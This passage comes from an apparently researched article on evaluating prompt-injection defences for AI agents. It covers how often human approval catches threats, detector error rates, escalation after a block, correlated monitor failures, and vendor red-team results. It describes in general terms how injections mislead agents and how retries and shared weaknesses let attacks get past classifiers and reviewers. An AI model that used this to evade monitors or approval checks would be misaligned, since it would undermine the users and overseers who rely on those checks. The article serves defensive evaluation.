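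The most important number missing from Anthropic's announcement is the testers' FPR, the share of harmless commands they refused in the same sessions. If they refused 3%, like Claude Code's users in general, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. If they refused 13% of harmless commands, they could hardly tell the two apart. The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret for the same reason, since testers might have become less willing to refuse commands of either kind. The classifier's FPR for these sessions is missing too.

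The fall may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Only some testers reached 50 prompts, and they may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. A test could separate fatigue from this habit by placing the dangerous command early or late at random and comparing only testers who eventually reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include riskier work, which will account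 for part of the gap.

Neither comparison shows that the classifier is better than an attentive person. In March, Anthropic wrote that anyone who carefully checks every action might be worse off with auto mode. The August study measured how testers behaved without being specially encouraged to be careful, so it is a suitable comparison for choosing a default setting, but not for a bank that trains two employees to check every payment.

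### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

People did much better in a public browser game where players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

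Players varied widely around the average. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command. A perfect record was partly luck, because an average round had about ten decisions and therefore only three or four threats.

Players missed 12% of the plainly destructive commands and 35% of those that read credentials or other files outside the task. They also blocked many harmless commands, refusing one that pointed a package manager to an internal server 59% of the time and one that cleared out old build files 45% of the time. Refusing harmless commands that often would make an agent very tiresome to use.

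The next table compares the game with the two experiments.

| Test | Share of requests that were dangerous | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Wauters's game | 34% | about 67% | 43–59% for three commands |
| Anthropic's testers | one per session | 13.6% | not published |

Rarity probably partly explains the low figure in the last row, but the tests differ in other ways too. The game warned its players about threats and gave them nothing else to do. Many of them probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the game had attracted attention. The commands and the stakes also differed.

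### Why rarity changes what people do

Some of the change is reasonable. Suppose an odd feature is 20 times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. A command with that feature would be dangerous about 91% of the time in the game, but only about 2% of the time if one command in 1,000 is dangerous. In that second case, a user who approves the command will nearly always be right, though refusing may still be the better choice if a wrong approval would do enough harm.

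Users may also pay less attention to confirmation prompts as they see more of them. Salerno and colleagues summarise earlier research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that a warning's design affects how people respond and that repeated exposure can reduce their attention, an effect psychologists call habituation. Research on visual search tasks, such as screening airport baggage, has found a related low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Searching an image is a different job from judging a command, so the size of that effect may not carry over. Still, both lines of research give reason to expect that users will catch a smaller share of threats in daily use than in a test full of them.

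"Approval fatigue" covers both users who no longer read confirmation requests and users who read them but have learned to expect nothing bad. Fewer requests might help the first group, while the second needs better evidence about the particular action. Recording how long users take to answer would help testers tell the two groups apart, since nobody can read a long command in half a second.

Some requests give even an attentive user too little information to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Tools that show more, such as a preview of the changes, usually do so only for file edits. If a short command starts a long script, the user can't see what they are approving. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt didn't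 include enough detail for the user to make an informed decision.

Users can miss an attack even when the information they need to catch it is on the screen. In the game, three commands had familiar names but ran a harmful script, and the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed what the script did. Players missed these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to leak data or run an attacker's code. A catch rate therefore measures the user and the prompt together, so a company that redesigns its prompts needs to measure it again.

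### Counting approvals per task

If each request uses up some of the user's attention, the number of requests is a cost in its own right. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, proposed two ways to measure it:

- Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed in the tasks that the agent completes.
- The task completion rate at *k*, or TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than *k* approvals each. TCR@0 is the share completed without asking anyone.

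Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four without asking for approval, three with one approval each and one with five approvals, and it fails the other two. The load is 8, TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 70% and TCR@5 is 80%. The average of one approval per completed task doesn't show that a single task needed five of the eight approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to compare agents that differ in when they ask the user to confirm an action. The simplest asks before every action with real consequences. The others use information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and passes the label on to anything derived from it. These agents ask only when an action would break a rule, for example because the agent chose it after reading an untrusted email. The results below average five runs in AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

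| Agent | Approvals in completed tasks | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a rule requires it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also hides untrusted text from the planning model (Fides) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Also plans around the rules (Prudentia) | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' own design, can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves nine requests but makes a mistake on the remaining one more serious, because a user who endorses an email with a hidden injection has approved everything that follows from it.

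The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and Fides needed 36.8, but Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). That difference is too small to explain why Prudentia's load was about half of Fides's. Testers should still report the load beside the completion rate.

Neither measure shows whether people answer correctly. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user approves every harmless request and stops every action that comes from an injection. With a catch rate of 13.6%, an agent that asks often would be much less safe than that assumption implies. Asking less often might raise the catch rate by tiring users less, but that needs testing. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw only the ten actions a model had picked out for review, including all seven unrequested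 ones. This group refused 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18 actions, though the difference could be due to chance.

A third group in the same experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of confirmation requests from 18 to 10.9, but fewer requests didn't guarantee better decisions. These participants approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. The two groups didn't see quite the same requests, since some rules had already blocked or allowed an action. Perhaps people who had set rules also felt that the system was already protecting them.

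The number of requests also doesn't reliably show how much time they take. People who reviewed all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. Those who reviewed 10 spent 120 seconds, or 12 seconds each. Removing 44% of the requests saved only 16% of the time, probably because the model had removed the easy ones. At 8 seconds per request, the 10,000 daily requests in the worked example would take the company's users about 22 hours in total.

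### Measuring the catch rate safely

A tester needs requests that look dangerous but can't do any harm. Yan used a scripted simulation with no real accounts. Anthropic's method of changing only the displayed text is closer to normal work, because the person is busy with a real task and doesn't expect the dangerous request. A company could test its own staff this way, as many already do with fake phishing emails.

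During such a test, the software should hold the underlying action until the user has answered and learned that the request was a test, so that nobody approves one thing while the agent does another. Staff should agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing when they will come. Knowing about the tests may make them more vigilant than other users, in which case the measured catch rate applies only to people who expect tests.

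The planted requests should be about as rare as real dangers, or at least rare enough that people don't start looking for them. This limits how quickly a company can measure the catch rate. To estimate a rate near 14% to within five percentage points, it needs about 185 planted requests. If one in every 1,000 requests is planted, the 10,000 daily requests in the example would include ten planted ones, and the test would take about 19 days. Testing each person only once would require about 185 people.

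The company can measure its users' FPR at the same time from their answers to the ordinary requests. It should ask for a reason after a sample of refusals, because some people refuse a harmless action only to change a detail. It should also be careful about which actions it labels as unrequested. Yan gave that label to a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 88% of the people who reviewed every action approved the call, and many of them may have wanted it. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, so the company should report a catch rate for each kind of danger. For the worked example, the most relevant kind is an action that an injection has caused, such as forwarding a tax document to a stranger.

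## How are detection, delay and confirmation judged together?

The company's detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. The harm each one does and the number of attacks the system stops both depend on what the software does after a flag. A buyer comparing two products therefore needs to know how the detector, the response to a flag, the agent and the user perform together.

### What happens after a flag

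Most of the earlier calculations assumed that the software discards a flagged output. The table lists this response and four others.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | The agent works without information it may need | The agent never reads the injection |
| Stop the task | The user has to start again or do the work by hand | The attack ends, and so does the task |
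| Warn the model | Usually little | The agent still reads the injection and may obey it |
| Refuse the action and let the agent try another way | One retry | A hijacked agent gets another try too |
| Ask the user | Some of the user's time and attention | The user may approve it |

Claude Code combines several of these. Its probe only adds a warning to a suspicious tool output, which the agent still reads. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in all, the software stops the agent and hands over to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run. Anthropic argues that because the agent can continue after a block, a false alarm causes a single retry, when it might otherwise have ended a long session.

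Unrelated false alarms should seldom trigger the handover. At auto mode's published false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of three independent false alarms in a row is about one in 16 million, and 20 false alarms would take 5,000 checked actions on average. But a retry often resembles the action that the classifier has just refused. If the classifier repeated its mistake on half of retries, a quarter of false alarms would be followed by two more and end in a handover.

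Retries also give an attack more chances. Suppose an injection has taken over the agent, and the classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the agent makes three independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is about 27%. Testers should therefore let the agent continue after a denial and record whether the attack succeeds by the end of the run.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar rule. In its Auto-review mode, a second agent decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the software interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. In a very long session, scattered false alarms could add up to auto mode's total of 20, but they are unlikely to reach 10 within 50 reviews. Codex also handles timeouts separately from denials, and sends the agent a message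 that a timeout alone doesn't show that an action is unsafe.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how often flags reach a user at OpenAI. Of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where Codex needs no permission. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests.

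Anthropic publishes a comparable figure for Claude Code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Both figures measure how much less often the agent interrupts its user, not how many dangerous actions it took without asking.

### When the flag goes to a user

If the software asks the user about every flag, an attack can pass in two ways. The detector may miss it, or the detector may flag it and the user may approve it anyway:

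share of attacks that pass = (1 − TPR) + TPR × (1 − catch rate)

The share of attacks that get through is 1 − TPR × catch rate. With the worked example's TPR of 80% and the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, about 20% of attacks pass without a flag, and another 69% pass because the user approves them. The system stops the remaining 11%, or about one of the ten daily injections. Blocking every flagged output would stop eight, but it would also drop about 1,000 benign outputs.

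These numbers are only an illustration. The testers were approving commands in a coding study, and nothing warned them that one command was suspicious. A detector's warning may make people more attentive. But only 8 of the company's 1,008 daily warnings would concern a real attack, so users might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

People caught 60% of the dangers in Yan's experiment and about 67% in Wauters's game, but more than a third of the requests in both were dangerous. For a third of the company's warnings to be genuine, the detector could raise only about 16 false alarms a day, an FPR of 0.016%. Even if users then caught 67% of the eight injections it flagged, they would stop only 5.4 of the ten. If users see only flagged items, asking them to confirm can't stop more attacks than blocking with the same detector and threshold, but it does let them approve harmless outputs that blocking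 would stop.

An attack that passes has no effect if the agent ignores it, so the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that pass multiplied by the share of those that the agent obeys. If the agent obeys one in five of the attacks that pass, the company can expect 2 successful attacks a day with no detector, 1.8 if it asks users to confirm flagged content and 0.4 if it blocks that content.

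### Errors that are not independent

Each rate in these calculations has to be measured on the attacks that reach that stage. The catch rate should be measured on attacks that the detector has flagged, which may be blatant enough for users to recognise as well. The share of attacks that the agent obeys should be measured on those that got past the earlier stages. In the test of BrowseSafe-Guard, ignoring this requirement gave an estimated ASR of 0.2%, while the measured rate was 1.4%.

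The same problem arises with two detectors. Suppose that a check on tool outputs and a check on actions each miss 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. That share rises to 20% if both checks miss the same attacks, and falls to zero if they never miss the same one.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers fail independently, because the probe examines incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. This separation removes one cause of shared errors, since planted text in a tool output never reaches the classifier. But both layers could still miss an injection that asks for something close to the user's task, because it might look ordinary in an email and authorised as an action. Codex's reviewer has an additional weakness, because OpenAI lets it read relevant tool outputs, so the text that misled the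 agent could also mislead the reviewer.

Testers can check whether two detectors fail independently by running the same attacks with no detector, with each detector alone and with both. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed with no detector, 6% with only the first and 3% with only the second. The first detector lets through a fifth of the attacks that would have worked, and the second a tenth. If those effects are independent, about 0.6% of attacks should succeed with both. A clearly higher result would show that the detectors share a weakness. Anthropic's browser results for Opus 5 don't allow this check because they cover only the model without safeguards and the model with both layers.

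### Operator's model and its monitor

OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator reports separate tests of the model and of a detector. OpenAI tested the model on 31 scenarios in which injections had worked on older versions. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no mitigations, 47% with protective instructions in the prompt and 23% with the final model.

Those rates would be lower on a broader sample of attacks, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already caused trouble. The sample also has only 31 scenarios, so the 23% rate is about 7 failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 41%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

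The detector was a monitor that paused Operator when it detected a possible injection on the screen, and it caught that one case. In testing sessions with human attackers, the monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts, a recall of 99%, with a precision of 90%. The attempt it missed was borderline, and Operator didn't follow it. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for recall is about 93% to nearly 100%.

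After one of those sessions uncovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% within a day. Quick updates help when attackers change their wording. But if the 77 attempts included the attacks that prompted the update, the 99% partly reflects performance on cases the developers had already seen.

In normal use, the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 benign screens, a false positive rate of 0.34%. Its 76 hits and those 46 false alarms would give a precision of 62%, so the published 90% must come from a set with fewer benign items. With the same rates on its tool outputs, the company in the worked example would have about 336 false pauses a day and ten correct ones, a precision of 3%. If each task had 20 checks with independent errors, false pauses would interrupt 6.5% of harmless tasks.

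The model's 23% attack success rate and the monitor's 1% miss rate come from different attacks, so multiplying them to get 0.2% does not give a reliable estimate of how many attacks would succeed against the combined system. The multiplication also assumes that the monitor is as good at catching the attacks that work on the model as it is at catching others. The card's direct evidence for the combined system is one serious attack that the monitor caught.

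### What the Trajectory Labs test can show

Trajectory Labs tested whole coding agents in July 2026, in the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 scenarios ten times per configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Anthropic published these results in August:

| System | Successful attempts |
|---|---:|
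| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Latest Claude models with no added safeguards (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of a scenario share a task and probably an attack, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting scenarios instead gives zero successes in 72, which shows only that fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios would have an attack succeed at least once in ten attempts. Using three Claude models doesn't tighten this bound much, because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

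The unit also matters for the Codex result. The 5.83% rate means 42 successes, which could come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. If they came from five, Codex would be reliably vulnerable to a few attacks, whereas if they came from 42, most of the attacks would sometimes work.

So few attacks worked on the unprotected Claude models that the test could hardly show any benefit from auto mode's checks. If the 0.09% average covers the three models in the table's first row, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. There would then be about a 13% chance of seeing no successes even if the checks did nothing, and a higher chance if both successes came from the same scenario. The table also doesn't show how often the checks raised false alarms, and an agent that refused every action would also have scored zero.

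GPT-5.6 Sol had more room for improvement. Its successful attacks fell from 137 in Full Access mode to 42 in Auto-review mode, a drop of 69%. Trębacz and colleagues had reported that the reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic injections involving remote code execution or leaked data, and 90.2% when they included other categories, such as deleting or tampering with data. The attacks in the two tests differed, and the reviewer only judges actions that need permission, so it doesn't check harmful actions inside the sandbox. The 99.3% figure would have been a far too optimistic estimate of the share of attacks Codex would stop in this test.

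Anthropic paid for the evaluation and sells the product that did best. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic so that Anthropic could not tune auto mode to them, but Anthropic still decided what to commission and publish. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, which could change the comparison. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not include the protections in each company's own browser extension.

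The attackers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. Attacks tuned on one Claude model may transfer better to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic may have trained its newer models to fix Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Neither agent faced an attacker who could adapt to its safeguards, so the zero result applies only to a fixed set of attacks.

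When Anthropic announced the result, Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command, a false alarm that did much more harm than forcing a retry would. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this isn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent doesn't follow planted instructions. The report therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's result of zero, but a test made up only of injections would miss this danger.

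### Testing safeguards on a less resistant model

The effect of safeguards is easier to see on a model that often falls for attacks. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The table gives results for models with extended thinking, which has them reason before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
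|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

With Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 81 to 1. This is much stronger evidence for the safeguards than the zero in the Trajectory Labs test, even though one attack got through. The Sonnet 5 result could improve by at most nine scenarios. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the table doesn't include the effect on harmless tasks.

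Testing two safeguards on the same model can also show whether a change was worthwhile. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be due to chance, but the drop to 1.4% is too large to be explained that way.

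A safeguard may look more or less useful depending on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a coding test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Probes on the tool outputs cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05%, a reduction of 78%. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 31 to 18, a reduction of 42%. The 78% figure is more relevant to a company that expects one careless attempt, and the 42% figure to one that expects persistent attackers.

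Results can also change while the model stays the same. In July, 0.56% of this attacker's attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without probes, with successes in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The September card reports 2.68%, with successes in 27 scenarios. The September tests were the first to include Anthropic's fallback, in which Opus 4.8, an older and less resistant model, answers requests that trigger the company's cyber or biology filters. That may explain part of the increase, and the attacker may also have improved. A buyer comparing results from different months needs to know which version of the attacks was used and which models answered the requests.

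### Three designs for the company

The company could drop every output that the detector from the worked example flags, ask the user about each flagged output, or use the two-stage detector from the section on delay and drop an output only if both checks flag it. The table assumes that errors are independent and that a fast check takes 50 ms and a slow one 1.5 seconds. It also assumes that users catch 13.6% of the injections they are asked about and take 8 seconds per request, as in Yan's experiment.

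| Design | Injections stopped per day (of 10) | Harmless tasks interrupted | Average delay per task | Requests to users per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop every flagged output | 8 | 18% | 1.0 s | 0 |
| Ask the user about every flag | 1.1 | 18% | 2.6 s | 1,008 |
| Drop outputs that both checks flag | 8.6 | 9.5% | 2.5 s | 0 |

Asking the user for confirmation is nearly as quick on average as the two-stage design, but the delay falls on fewer users. A user whose task triggers a request waits about 9 seconds if they are at the screen, but if they are away, the task pauses until they return.

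Asking users to confirm flagged outputs saves most of the harmless ones. If users refuse 3% of harmless requests, the company loses about 30 harmless outputs a day instead of 1,000. Raising the detector's threshold would be a better way to get most of this benefit. At the stricter threshold from earlier, with a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 0.1%, dropping every flagged output would lose about 100 harmless outputs a day and stop 6.5 injections, without asking users at all. Asking at the looser threshold would stop as many only if users caught 81% of the flagged injections.

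The two-stage design stops slightly more attacks than the single check and interrupts about half as many harmless tasks, but adds 1.5 seconds of delay per task. Its advantage depends on the slow check correcting the fast check's false alarms, which the company would have to confirm on its own data. If tasks have to finish within a second or two, the single check with a stricter threshold might be better.

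Letting users decide on some of the flagged actions would weaken the two-stage design. If three in seven flags led to a question to the user, the proportion in OpenAI's snapshot, the company's users would receive about 218 requests a day. They would approve most of the injections among them, and the number stopped would fall from 8.6 to 5.4. A company could limit this loss by letting users override a flag on a low-risk action but never on one that sends confidential data outside. Claude Code has a version of this rule. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve actions that would leak data, so a user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

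### A reporting template

The template below lists what a reader needs to repeat these calculations for another product. The example entries describe an invented test of the company's single check. A tester who doesn't know an entry should write "not measured" rather than leave out the row.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions of the detector, agent and model, and any fallback model | Detector 2.1, agent 5.0, no fallback |
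| Benign test set | Origin, size, kinds of text and how testers checked the labels | 12,000 outputs from 600 real tasks in September; two people read every flagged item |
| Attack test set | Origin, date, classes, and any overlap with training data | 400 outputs with injections planted in emails, web pages and calendar entries; no exact copies in the training data |
| Threshold | Its value, and the data used to choose it | 0.93, chosen on August's tasks and then frozen |
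| Error rates | TPR at several stated FPRs, with intervals and results by class | TPR 80% (76–84%) at 1.0% FPR (0.7–1.3%); TPR 65% (60–70%) at 0.1% FPR |
| Task block rate | Share of harmless tasks with a flag, and the number of outputs per task | 12% (10–15%), with 20 outputs per task |
| Delay | Percentiles per check and per task, hardware, load, and the rule for timeouts | Per check: P50 50 ms, P95 90 ms, P99 400 ms. Per task: P95 1.9 s. One graphics processor at normal daytime load; 0.2% of checks time out and pass |
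| Action after a flag | What the software does, how many retries it allows, and when it involves a person | Drops the output and continues; stops the task after three flags in a row |
| Confirmations | Confirmation rate, requests per task, catch rate, and harmless requests refused | Asks before 90% of risky actions; 2 requests per task; users refuse 14% of 185 planted requests (10–20%) and 3% of harmless ones |
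| Attacker assumptions | What the attacker can write and observe, the number of attempts, and whether the detector runs while the attacker adapts | Can send emails and edit web pages; sees whether each attack worked; 10 attempts per scenario with the detector running |
| Whole-system result | Attack success with and without the detector, by attempt and by scenario, and harmless tasks completed | 100 scenarios: successful attempts fall from 20% to 6%, scenarios with a success from 60 to 31; harmless tasks completed fall from 95% to 90% |
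| Who ran the test | Sponsor, tester, and who chose the attacks | Paid for by the company; an outside firm chose the attacks and kept them private |
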